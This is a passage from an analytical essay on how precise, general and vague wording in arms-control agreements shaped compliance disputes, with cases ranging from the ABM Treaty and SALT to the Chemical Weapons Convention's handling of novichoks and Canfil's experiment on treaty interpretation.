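A dispute can also arise when each provision seems fairly clear by itself. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying space-based systems to shoot down missiles. In a separate statement, the two governments agreed that specific limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, "would be subject to discussion".

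Until 1985 American governments had treated the ban on space-based systems as covering every technology. That October the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop missile defences in space, announced that it was legally justified in reading the ban as covering only the kinds of components that existed in 1972. Under this reading, the United States could develop and test lasers in space, and would need to discuss limits only before deploying them. Soviet officials defended the older reading, under which the treaty banned all such tests.

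Both readings had serious arguments. The treaty defined an anti-missile system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, and supporters of the broad reading took this as a complete list of what the treaty covered. They also argued that the agreed statement would have been pointless if the treaty already banned new technologies. Their opponents replied that "currently" showed the list was illustrative, and that the agreed statement still had a purpose because it dealt with fixed land-based systems, which the treaty partly allowed.

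Appeals to the treaty's purpose could not easily settle the matter. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the treaty's American supporters had different goals. Some hoped for disarmament, some for a stable balance in which neither side would gain by striking first, and others for an American advantage. Officials who wanted stability had good reason to reject tests of space weapons, but those who wanted an advantage might welcome them.

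American domestic politics did more than the Soviet objections to limit the broad reading. The administration said it would keep to the narrow reading in practice, although it considered the broad one correct. In 1987 Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the original ratification debate and concluded that the Senate had approved the narrow reading. Congress then refused to fund tests that only the broad reading would allow, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. The Soviet Union had no legislature that could hold its government to an earlier interpretation.

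### "Peaceful purposes"

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban is general enough to cover organisms that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972. The exemption for peaceful purposes is vague, because a laboratory developing a vaccine needs the organism that causes the disease, and the convention does not define how much is justified.

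After signing the convention, the Soviet Union expanded a secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth about the programme in 1992.

The Soviet weapons programme was too large to fit any reasonable reading of "peaceful purposes", so it would have been a breach even if the wording had been clearer. But the exemption allowed each laboratory to claim that its work was peaceful, and outsiders had no right to check.

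American work has raised harder questions of interpretation. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without a live agent, and planned to produce a modified form of anthrax. Officials described the projects as defensive research into threats the country might face. Critics replied that the convention's separate ban on weapons for delivering biological agents has no exemption for defence. However, that ban covers only weapons designed for hostile purposes or armed conflict.

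In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting military biological work at laboratories in Ukraine. The US and Ukrainian governments said the laboratories were public health facilities. Russia took its complaint to the UN Security Council, as the Biological Weapons Convention allows, and proposed an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favor, while three members voted against and ten abstained. The vote ended the formal complaint, but the two sides continued to disagree about what the laboratories were doing.

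### "Competitive advantages"

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an understanding that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The understanding was not legally binding. It also did not cover ordinary espionage, since both governments intended to keep spying on each other.

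The phrase is fairly specific about what spies may not take and for what purpose, but a breach depends on intent. If hackers working for the Chinese state copied the design of an American jet engine, the United States might see theft for the benefit of a Chinese aircraft manufacturer. China could say that the design has military uses, which would make the operation ordinary espionage. Chinese officials have usually denied the hacking, so they have rarely needed to defend a particular interpretation of the phrase.

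Observers disagree about whether the understanding changed Chinese behaviour:

- The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that successful intrusions by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years.
- A competing company, CrowdStrike, had reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government tried to enter the networks of seven American technology and drug companies in the weeks after the announcement, the first of them a day later.
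- In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that Chinese hacking had dropped noticeably after 2015 but by then went well beyond what the understanding allowed.

These reports conflict less than they appear to. FireEye counted intrusions, but the promise concerned their purpose. A fall in the total could mean less commercial theft, or that fewer and more skilful hackers were choosing their targets carefully and escaping notice. CrowdStrike's cases show that some attempts continued, but CrowdStrike inferred their purpose from the kinds of company attacked.

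The timing also makes it hard to attribute the decline to the agreement's wording. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking that May, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces and tightening his control over them. In 2015 Washington was also preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. The understanding probably confirmed and perhaps extended a change that these pressures had begun. Joyce's account suggests that the effect faded as relations worsened.

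### Taiwan and the Shanghai Communiqué

The best argument for vague terms is the Shanghai Communiqué, which the United States and China issued during Nixon's visit to China in February 1972, the same year as most of the failures. The two governments disagreed most about Taiwan. Beijing and Taipei each claimed to be the legitimate government of all China. The United States did not recognise Beijing, and it had diplomatic relations and a defence treaty with Taipei.

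The two governments stated this disagreement openly in the communiqué. In its own section, Beijing called Taiwan a province of China and described its "liberation" as an internal affair. In the American section, the United States said it "acknowledges" that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. It added that it "does not challenge that position" and reaffirmed its interest in a peaceful settlement.

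China could present these sentences as American acceptance that Taiwan belonged to it. The United States could say it had only noted what Chinese people believed and had taken no position on who owned the island. The Nixon Foundation's summary describes the result as wording about Chinese unity that supported neither side's claim. The translation added to the ambiguity in 1979, when the two countries established diplomatic relations. The Chinese text translated "acknowledges" with a stronger verb, closer to "recognises", while American officials insisted on the English wording.

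The two governments kept these incompatible readings for decades. During that time they shared intelligence about the Soviet Union, and trade between them grew greatly. They had serious crises over Taiwan, including Chinese missile tests near the island in 1995 and 1996, but neither renounced the communiqué.

This success differed from the failures in what each government had to know about the other. The sentences on one China required very little of either government, so neither had to watch for small breaches.

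| Phrase | What an accuser had to show | Could it show this to its rival? |
|---|---|---|
| "Unilateral advantage" | That a gain went beyond fair competition | No, because they had no common test |
| "Heavy" | That a missile exceeded the permitted size | No, because only the size was measurable |
| "Impedes verification" | That it needed the missing data | Only by revealing its intelligence methods |
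| "Peaceful purposes" | What a laboratory's work was for | Rarely, without access |
| "Competitive advantages" | Who stole a secret, and why | Sometimes who, but seldom why |
| "Acknowledges" | Nothing about routine conduct | Not needed |

Some American acts would still have contradicted the communiqué, above all formal recognition of Taiwan as an independent state. Washington could not have recognized Taiwan secretly, and nobody would have mistaken recognition for ordinary policy. The vague wording therefore still set a conspicuous limit, the kind Schelling thought rivals could keep without exact terms.

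The wording only partly explains the agreement's success in 1972. China and the United States both feared the Soviet Union, which gave them a strong reason to tolerate each other's interpretation. The United States and the Soviet Union had no such common enemy when they argued over Angola. A later agreement about Taiwan is a fairer comparison, because the parties and the underlying dispute were the same and the Soviet threat remained.

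In August 1982 the United States told China in another communiqué that it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. It also promised that the weapons would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity. China could observe the sales and had reason to measure them, but the communiqué set no schedule for reducing them and no method for comparing them with past sales. In an internal memorandum on the same day, Ronald Reagan wrote that any reduction depended on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. China did not accept that condition. American officials also adjusted the value of past sales for inflation, which raised the ceiling on new ones.

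The dispute became acute in 1992, when George H.W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. China called this a violation of the 1982 communiqué. American officials said the jets would replace Taiwan's ageing aircraft and pointed to China's own purchase of advanced Russian fighters. The relationship survived, but China has protested against later sales on the same grounds. The two governments had found it easier to live with vague terms on sovereignty over Taiwan than with vague limits on arms sales.

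Leaving a disagreement unresolved can also fail if one side can change the situation while the other waits. Brookings argues that constructive ambiguity prolonged and eventually doomed the Oslo process between Israel and the Palestinians, which began in 1993 and postponed questions such as borders, Jerusalem and refugees. In a 1995 agreement, both sides promised not to change the "status" of the West Bank and Gaza before a final settlement. Palestinians thought this ruled out expanding Israeli settlements, but Israel thought it ruled out only changes in legal status, such as annexation or a declaration of Palestinian statehood. The settlements continued to grow, which made the question of borders harder to resolve each year.

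## What happens to precise terms when technology changes?

Exact terms prevent many of these disputes, but negotiators can write them only for things they foresee and agree to mention. A state can therefore recover much of what it gave up by building a new weapon that the terms do not cover, and its rival has no breach to punish even if it sees the weapon clearly.

### Cruisers and warheads

In February 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to end a race to build battleships. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of these ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. These limits applied to any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. The five powers could not agree on a total for smaller warships, so each could build as many as it liked.

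Most British cruisers of the First World War displaced less than 6,000 tons. After 1922 all five navies started building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, the most powerful ships that did not count as battleships. The ceiling made cruisers larger because no navy wanted ships weaker than those its rivals could build. In other cases, a ceiling above current practice may have no effect.

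A conference on the problem failed in 1927, mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers. A new treaty signed in London in 1930 limited cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Japan then built four large cruisers, each with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, on mountings that could also take 8-inch guns. It fitted the bigger guns in 1939 and 1940, after leaving the treaty system.

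SALT I had a similar weakness. It froze the number of launchers as a proxy for nuclear striking power, which worked only as long as each missile could attack a single target. But the United States had begun deploying missiles with several separately aimed warheads in 1970, two years before the signing, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. The table shows how much three forces could grow without any new launchers.

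| Force | Launchers | Targets they could attack with one per missile | Targets they could attack with multiple warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| American land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,054 | 2,154 |
| Missiles on 31 American submarines | 496 | 496 | About 4,960 |
| Soviet heavy missiles | 308 | 308 | Up to 3,080 |

The number of warheads on American land-based missiles rose because 550 of the missiles now carried three each. The submarine missiles carried about ten each, and the heavy Soviet missiles eventually carried up to ten.

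Both governments had foreseen this. In 1970 each proposed to ban such missiles on terms the other was almost certain to reject. The American version required on-site inspections, while the Soviet version prohibited production but not the flight tests that the Soviet Union still needed. SALT II later capped the number of warheads on each type of missile, and New START counted the warheads on deployed missiles directly. A proxy measure fails when technology changes the ratio between what a treaty counts and what matters. This could happen to limits on the computing power used to train AI systems.

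In 2017, the political scientist Zoltán Búzás used "evasion" for conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. Japan's 6.1-inch cruisers are a clear example. The 10,000-ton cruisers and the American warheads were substitutes for what the treaties limited, but they are harder to call evasion because the negotiators had knowingly left both out. Whether conduct counts as evasion depends on the rule's purpose, and even officials of the same country may disagree about that, as Americans did over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

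An exact limit can also encourage research into whatever it leaves out. Canfil (2026) notes in *Convergent Flexibility* that the Treaty of Versailles encouraged Germany to invest in rockets by severely limiting its conventional weapons after the First World War. He expects a state with a technological lead to favour wording that excludes its inventions, and its rivals to favour wording that covers them. But leads can be short. The large Soviet missiles could eventually carry more warheads than the American ones, and Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences a few years earlier.

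### An invented treaty on satellites

Canfil argues that better wording can prevent much of this, and that it matters whether an imprecise term is general or vague. A general term tends to cover new kinds of things, while a vague one can be read as either covering or excluding them.

His illustration adapts Hart's rule about vehicles in the park. In 1885 a ban on horse-drawn carriages would have been exact, but it would not have covered the motor car, which appeared the following year. A ban on vehicles would have covered cars without amendment, because almost everyone would agree that a car is a vehicle.

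Canfil combines this with a principle that international lawyers take from the 1927 *Lotus* case, that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. States can therefore tell from an exact list of prohibited things exactly what remains legal. General wording prohibits more, while vague wording lets states argue over how much is prohibited.

To test the theory, Canfil ran a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. The 450 participants were law students and lawyers he recruited mostly through national security law societies at five American law schools. About two in five had practised law, and about a third were not American. The median participant spent more than two hours on a legal brief.

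The scenario is set in 2039, when a treaty allows each country 1,000 "restricted" satellites. One country has already reached its limit and has invented a new satellite called XNS. If XNS counts as restricted, the country would break the treaty by deploying it. The treaty provides no way to settle disputes, and its members have given up the right to withdraw. Canfil randomly varied three features of the scenario, which produced eight versions:

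- The satellite was either familiar or novel. The familiar version differed from earlier satellites only in small ways. The novel one followed a path that never exactly repeated, shaped by the gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon together.
- The treaty's definition of a restricted satellite was either specific or imprecise. For example, the specific text referred to a "planetary barycenter" as the point a satellite orbits, and the imprecise text to a "gravitational centerpoint", which need not involve a planet. Two provisions of the imprecise text were general in this way, and two were vague.
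- The client was either an impartial registration authority or the government that had invented XNS and considered it a top national priority.

Participants decided whether XNS was restricted and rated their confidence. Canfil combined the two answers into a seven-point scale from −3 (confident that the treaty permitted XNS) to 3 (confident that it restricted XNS). The averages below are calculated from the estimates for all eight versions in Canfil's *Supplementary Material for Convergent Flexibility*.

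| Treaty text | Satellite | Advising the impartial authority | Advising the inventing government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Familiar | 2.06 | 2.08 |
| Specific | Novel | −2.04 | −2.30 |
| Imprecise | Familiar | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Imprecise | Novel | 1.07 | 0.94 |

Novelty reversed how readers interpreted the specific text but not the imprecise one. In Canfil's simplest model, making the satellite novel raised the score by 0.58 points under the imprecise text and lowered it by 4.23 under the specific text. The difference between these two effects, −4.81, is the study's main result. Working for the inventing government lowered the score by 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

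The briefs help explain the pattern. Advisers who had the specific text and the novel satellite typically argued that the treaty permitted XNS and that only a formal amendment could restrict it. The definition listed the features that made a satellite restricted, and XNS lacked one of them. Advisers with the imprecise text were much more likely to reason by analogy. They argued that applying the treaty to XNS was fair and matched the drafters' intent, even though the drafters had not foreseen such a satellite.

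Advisers to the inventing government often recommended restraint too, but they wrote more about credibility and legitimacy, while impartial advisers who recommended it relied more on the plain meaning of the text. One government adviser warned that "Other countries will still likely view XNS as restricted".

However, the specific text produced a score 1.63 points higher than the general text did for a familiar satellite, and 3.18 points lower for a novel one. Drafters who want the most restrictive reading on average should therefore choose the specific text unless they expect more than about a third of new satellites to have an unforeseen property. That condition is hard to meet for a treaty meant to last five years, but perhaps not for one meant to last fifty.

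### Did the advisers agree?

Advisers who read the imprecise text disagreed a lot with one another, although Canfil's averages don't show this and he describes the effect of general wording as convergence. After allowing for the experimental conditions and some personal characteristics, the standard deviation of the scores was 2.24 points among the 239 participants with the imprecise text. His figures imply roughly 1.4 points for the other participants. The average score under the imprecise text was only about 0.7, so with that spread at least 18 per cent of these advisers must have judged that the treaty permitted XNS. If most of them were fairly confident in their answers, the share was probably about a third. Two advisers picked at random would then disagree more than 40 per cent of the time.

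Differences in how readers interpret a term matter more for rivals than the average interpretation does, because each government interprets the text for itself. Even if most lawyers would read a term restrictively, two rival governments can still read it differently and accuse each other of bad faith.

The vague provisions may have caused much of the spread. Canfil included them to make the test harder, because he expected the advisers to disagree more over vague wording. But nobody read a text that was only general or only vague, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of generality and vagueness. It also gives little direct evidence that vague wording alone produces conflicting readings, though the disputes over "heavy" missiles and "unilateral advantage" do provide that evidence.

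The null result for government advisers is encouraging but not conclusive. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of about 0.1. The largest difference in the table, from 0.75 to 0.13 for the imprecise text and the familiar satellite, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The participants also had good reason to avoid a strained argument, because they were competing for prizes for clear and persuasive writing and knew that a senior law professor was named as a judge.

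Real governments can choose their lawyers and reject advice they dislike, and the Reagan administration interpreted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's general ban as not covering new technologies. The advisers in the experiment faced no pressure from a government that wanted a particular answer, and no rival government answered the briefs, offered a competing interpretation or retaliated.

Canfil recruited participants through American law schools, but they came from 62 countries, and Canfil found no meaningful differences by nationality or legal tradition. This makes the recruitment method less of a concern. Still, only about 9 per cent of participants came from autocracies, and all had some connection to American legal training, so a Russian or Chinese foreign ministry might weigh the same arguments differently.

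### Tear gas in Vietnam

Canfil also compares two treaties on chemical weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices". This wording is very general, and the whole text is under 350 words. According to Canfil, it proved resilient when the United States used powerful new tear gases in Vietnam.

News that the United States was using tear gas in Vietnam broke in March 1965 and drew protests worldwide, including from American allies. In 1966 Hungary told the United Nations that the 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited tear gas in war, and the United States replied that the protocol did not apply to nontoxic gases, according to NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The United States had signed the protocol but not ratified it. Richard Nixon wanted to ratify it, partly to gain influence in talks on a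 new chemical weapons treaty. In 1969 an internal review concluded that the balance of opinion probably favoured a reading that covered tear gas.

In Canfil's account, the United States then gave in to that reading, and Gerald Ford renounced the use of tear gas in war. The documents show a more limited concession. The State Department (1970) proposed telling the Senate that the United States did not consider the protocol to prohibit riot-control agents (tear gas and similar chemicals). Four years later, in *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Fred Iklé told senators that Ford was prepared to renounce some uses as national policy while "reaffirming the current U.S. understanding" of the protocol's scope. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 279* shows that Ford had approved this wording.

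The renunciation also had exceptions. Ford (1975), in *Executive Order 11850*, promised that American forces would not be the first to use riot-control agents in a war, "except in defensive military modes to save lives", and gave four examples:

- controlling riots in areas under American military control, including riots by prisoners of war
- reducing civilian casualties where an enemy uses civilians to screen an attack
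- rescuing downed aircrews, passengers and escaping prisoners in remote areas
- protecting convoys behind the front from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitary groups

The order introduces these defensive uses with "such as", so the list is not complete, and a president could approve others. It did impose a real restraint by requiring the president to approve any use in war in advance. But that restraint was U.S. policy, which a later president could change, and the order left the American reading of the protocol unchanged.

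Other governments did not all accept the restrictive reading either. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly endorsed it by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against. Britain had said in 1930 that the protocol covered tear gas. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the British foreign secretary said in February 1970 that this was still the case, but that the protocol did not cover CS, the main new agent, because it was less harmful than older tear gases. The Japanese foreign minister also argued that the protocol did not prohibit riot-control agents. Britain had used the novelty of CS to exempt it from a very general term, which is the opposite of what Canfil's theory predicts.

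One American senator proposed asking the International Court of Justice to decide the question, according to the State Department's *Report on the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, which suggests that the answer was not obvious. The general wording still put the United States on the defensive, and Canfil's evidence shows that American officials worried about looking like lawbreakers. The evidence therefore supports his claim about reputation better than his claim that governments came to share an interpretation.

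States eventually agreed on a more specific rule for tear gas in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which prohibits riot-control agents "as a method of warfare" but permits them for law enforcement. The argument continued, however. When the US Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required the president to keep Ford's exceptions in force, as The Trench's *‘Tear-gas’: authorised at home, banned in war?* discusses.

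### The supposed novichok loophole

Canfil presents the Chemical Weapons Convention as the opposite case, a treaty so specific that it did not cover a new weapon. It runs to about 200 pages, including long schedules of named chemicals. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union secretly developed nerve agents called novichoks, which the schedules did not list. In March 2018, someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Canfil writes that other states could not accuse Russia of violating the convention because of this omission.

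The convention's text contradicts this. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such chemicals count as chemical weapons unless a state intends them for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or protection, and holds them in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. Murder is not a permitted purpose, so the nerve agent attack was already illegal under the convention.

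The schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as one whether or not the schedules include it. The convention's ban was already broader than the general ban on weaponisable nerve agents that, Canfil suggests, would have left Russia with no legal defence.

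Britain accused Russia of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention. Kelle reports in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that on 13 March 2018 Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated in chemical weapons use and had failed to declare programmes dating from the 1970s. Russia called the accusation unfounded and denied involvement. If the schedules had given Russia a convincing legal defence, it would have had a strong reason to use it. Russia's denial also means that Canfil is wrong to say everyone agreed Russia was responsible.

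He is also wrong to say that Skripal, his daughter and four other people died. Skripal and his daughter survived. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, report one death, that of Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury. In late June 2018 she sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent, and she died nine days after falling ill. Her companion, Charlie Rowley, survived.

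The gap in the schedules still mattered, because states did not have to declare novichok facilities or open them to routine inspection. Canfil says that the other negotiators left the agents out by accident and that the Soviet Union exploited the omission by keeping its programme secret. But according to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s. They did not try to add them to the schedules, because doing so might have exposed their intelligence sources and taught others about a new class of weapon. Similar security concerns had limited what American officials could say about Soviet telemetry.

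With these corrections, the case still supports part of Canfil's theory. The general ban covered a new weapon that the specific list did not, and it did so without amendment. But both provisions were in the same treaty, so the case cannot show that a specific treaty fails where a general one succeeds.

### A general ban with a list for inspectors

The convention combines a general ban, which can cover chemicals that nobody has invented yet, with schedules that list the chemicals for governments to declare and inspectors to look for. Testing a sample for a listed chemical is much easier than determining what the owner of an unlisted one intends to do with it.

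The schedules also match the burden of verification to the risk:

- Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use and has the strictest rules, though a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of them a year for research or medicine need not declare it.
- Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities.
- Schedule 3 covers those that it may produce in large quantities, such as phosgene.

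In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia responded in November with five proposals. Two covered parts of the same families, and the others covered different chemicals, including some that the US Army had once studied as possible weapons. The Western proposal was far more general. Kelle reports that it covered about 300 billion possible molecular structures, even without counting some variations, while Russia's proposals for the same two families covered seven.

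The Western version shows that a term can be general without being vague. It described a common molecular core and set limits on the groups of atoms that could attach to it. A chemist could tell whether any molecule belonged to the family, even one that nobody had ever made. Russia objected that some molecules in the family might not be very toxic.

The Executive Council approved the Western proposal by consensus in January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. In February the council rejected the Russian package, largely because the OPCW's staff had found that one group of chemicals did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. States then had 90 days to object. Russia objected to the approval of the Western proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian package, so both went to the annual conference of all the parties.

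Russia tried to merge the proposals into a compromise, but the Western sponsors refused. Russia dropped the disputed group in September. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the changes, the first made to the schedules, took effect on 7 June 2020. The process took about 20 months from the first proposal, which is slow for a technical list but fast for an agreement between governments that were accusing each other of lying about an attempted murder.

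The new list was out of date within about ten weeks. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent related to novichoks. The OPCW found that the agent was not on any schedule, although its structure combined features of two of the new entries. One of those entries covered only one compound, which Russia had proposed. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April that listing this compound without its relatives would leave a dangerous gap.

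The poisoning was nevertheless illegal under the general purpose criterion. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia to clarify what had happened. Russia sent a long set of documents that, according to Kelle, did not address their questions. The following month 55 states repeated the request, but none had demanded a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest tool for checking a suspected violation. Kelle doubts that an inspection would have established who was responsible. The dispute was about who had used the agent, so clearer wording would not have resolved it.

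The general ban also has a weakness, because some of its exemptions are vague. The convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" but does not define law enforcement. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where armed Chechens were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. The ban's general scope clearly covered the gas, so the argument was about the exemption. Russia could present the operation as law enforcement, while critics doubted that the exemption covered such a dangerous chemical.

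New START's general provision was much weaker. The treaty placed exact limits on defined types of missiles and bombers, but it allowed either side to raise a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" in the consultative commission. In 2018 Russia announced several new weapons. The treaty covered one of them, a hypersonic glide vehicle called Avangard, because Russia launched it on a long-range ballistic missile, and Russia showed it to American inspectors the following year. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, fitted none of the treaty's definitions. American officials considered them new kinds of strategic arms, but Russian officials said the treaty did not cover them. The clause entitled the United States to discuss the two weapons but did not oblige Russia to limit them, and the treaty expired in 2026 with the disagreement unresolved.

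## Who settles what a term means, and how can terms be changed?

The argument over Poseidon and Burevestnik ended without an answer because New START gave nobody the authority to decide what counted as a "new kind" of arm. Drafters of a loose term also have to consider who will interpret it. Without a court, rivals have to settle its meaning themselves, before they sign or in talks afterwards.

### Paying before or paying afterwards

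Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that a legal rule takes more work to create than a standard, because lawmakers have to decide its content in advance. A standard takes more work to use, because people have to work out what it requires before they act, and a judge has to work it out again when a case arises. People are also more likely to comply with a rule, because it is easier to find out what it requires.

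Whether a rule or a standard is better depends partly on how often the question will come up. Suppose negotiators need 300 extra days to agree on a rule, and each later dispute takes 30 days under a standard but 5 under the rule. The rule saves 25 days per dispute, so it makes up for the extra negotiating time after 12 disputes.

Rivals have more trouble both writing terms and settling disputes over them. Hard bargaining makes a rule slow to write, as Fearon argued. But without a judge, a dispute over a standard may never end, and it may cause the whole agreement to collapse. If each such dispute did as much damage as 150 days of lost work, the benefits of the same rule would outweigh the work of writing it after about two disputes.

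Kaplow also separates the timing of a decision from its complexity. A rule can be as simple as "no gas" or as complicated as SALT II's 5 per cent limits on changes to a missile. Rivals can therefore sometimes settle a question in advance with a short text.

Economists study the same problem as one of incomplete contracts, which leave out some of the parties' possible actions or some of the circumstances they might face. *Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts* (Horn, Maggi and Staiger, 2010) explains that such gaps can be sensible because each extra policy or contingency takes more negotiation. World trade rules, for example, cap tariffs but leave most domestic policies to each government.

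Someone may still have to fill the gaps in an agreement. In *Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts*, Maggi (2011) describes a model in which the best wording depends on how much a trade court can find out about the case.

| The court's information | Best wording | The court's role |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Leaves some matters open | Fills the gaps |
| Moderately accurate | Vague | Interprets the terms in a dispute |
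| Poor | Vague or rigid | None |

An accurate court prevents violations mostly without hearing cases, because governments behave well when they expect a correct ruling. If the court makes more mistakes, governments are more tempted to test it. An importer may block goods it should admit, hoping the court will wrongly side with it, and an exporter may bring a complaint it should lose. In the model, it is never best to let the court cancel an obligation that the text states clearly.

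Military rivals are in the bottom row, since an outside court would know little about their forces and they would not want it to learn more. The model fits both New START's rigid ceilings and the vague promises in the Basic Principles, since neither agreement provided for a court. It does not predict whether rivals will choose rigid or vague terms.

Trade partners can accept a court more easily because tariffs are public and one bad ruling seldom threatens a country's safety. Even so, the United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which left it unable to hear cases from December 2019.

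### Interpreting a treaty without a court

International law offers rivals a method of interpretation, set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A reader starts in good faith from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and anything the parties agreed when they concluded the treaty. The reader must also consider later agreements about what the text means, and later conduct that shows such agreement. The reader may use drafting records only to confirm the result, or to determine the meaning if it is still ambiguous, obscure or absurd. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

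Two lawyers can follow these steps in good faith and still disagree, because the convention does not rank ordinary meaning above purpose. In the dispute within the United States over missile defences in space, both sides could cite the treaty's words and its agreed statements.

The convention's most useful provision for rivals gives weight to later agreements about what a term means. If both governments sign such an agreement, neither can easily go back to its old reading. A statement by one side alone, like the American definition of a "heavy" missile, has no such effect.

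The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, for example, barred both sides from testing air defence equipment "in an ABM mode", which roughly meant using it as a defence against long-range missiles. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that the radar of a Soviet air defence system, the SA-5, was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The Soviet Union might have been trying to upgrade the system, or only using the radar to measure its own missile tests, which the treaty allowed. According to a State Department report printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Soviet officials denied any forbidden testing, but the radar activity stopped soon after the Americans raised it.

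Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) recounts how the two governments went on to negotiate agreed statements about what counted as testing in an ABM mode. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, a set of instructions for American negotiators in 1988, shows how the United States used one of these statements, from 1978. Under it, neither side could deploy outside the permitted areas a type of radar it had tested in this way, whatever the radar was for. The United States therefore did not have to prove the purpose of the radars when it accused the Soviet Union over two types it had moved to an electronics plant near Gomel.

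A further understanding in 1985 restricted the simultaneous use of air defence and anti-missile equipment, but only while certain missiles were in flight. By 1988 the United States was complaining about two kinds of joint operation that the 1985 understanding did not cover.

### What a consultative commission can do

Rivals usually negotiate such statements in a consultative commission, a standing body of their own officials. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. It took no votes, so every decision required both governments' agreement.

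Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told senators in 1979 that privacy had kept the discussions candid and helped solve problems. Privacy also made the results hard for outsiders to judge. Soviet officials complained when American newspapers reported on compliance questions in 1975, and again when the US government published an account in 1978.

The 1979 report lists eight questions raised by the United States and six by the Soviet Union. Most ended with an explanation or a change in conduct. In 1976, for example, Soviet officials admitted, before the Americans asked, that they had missed the deadline for dismantling 41 old missile launchers. They agreed that no more submarines with replacement launchers would begin sea trials until the work was done. The Carter administration published this record while asking the Senate to approve SALT II, so it had a reason to present the commission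 favourably.

Much of a commission's work is mundane. In the commission for START I, a later treaty, the Americans objected that Russia was carrying inspectors in cargo planes not equipped for passengers. They considered the matter resolved once they received assurances that the practice would end, according to the Defense Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995).

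The Standing Consultative Commission settled a question about the Kamchatka Peninsula in the Soviet far east. The ABM Treaty limited where each side could put anti-missile radars but exempted those at "current or additionally agreed test ranges". Shortly before the signing, the American delegation had handed over a list of the test ranges it knew about, which did not include Kamchatka. The Soviet delegation neither confirmed nor corrected the list. In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed a new anti-missile radar on Kamchatka.

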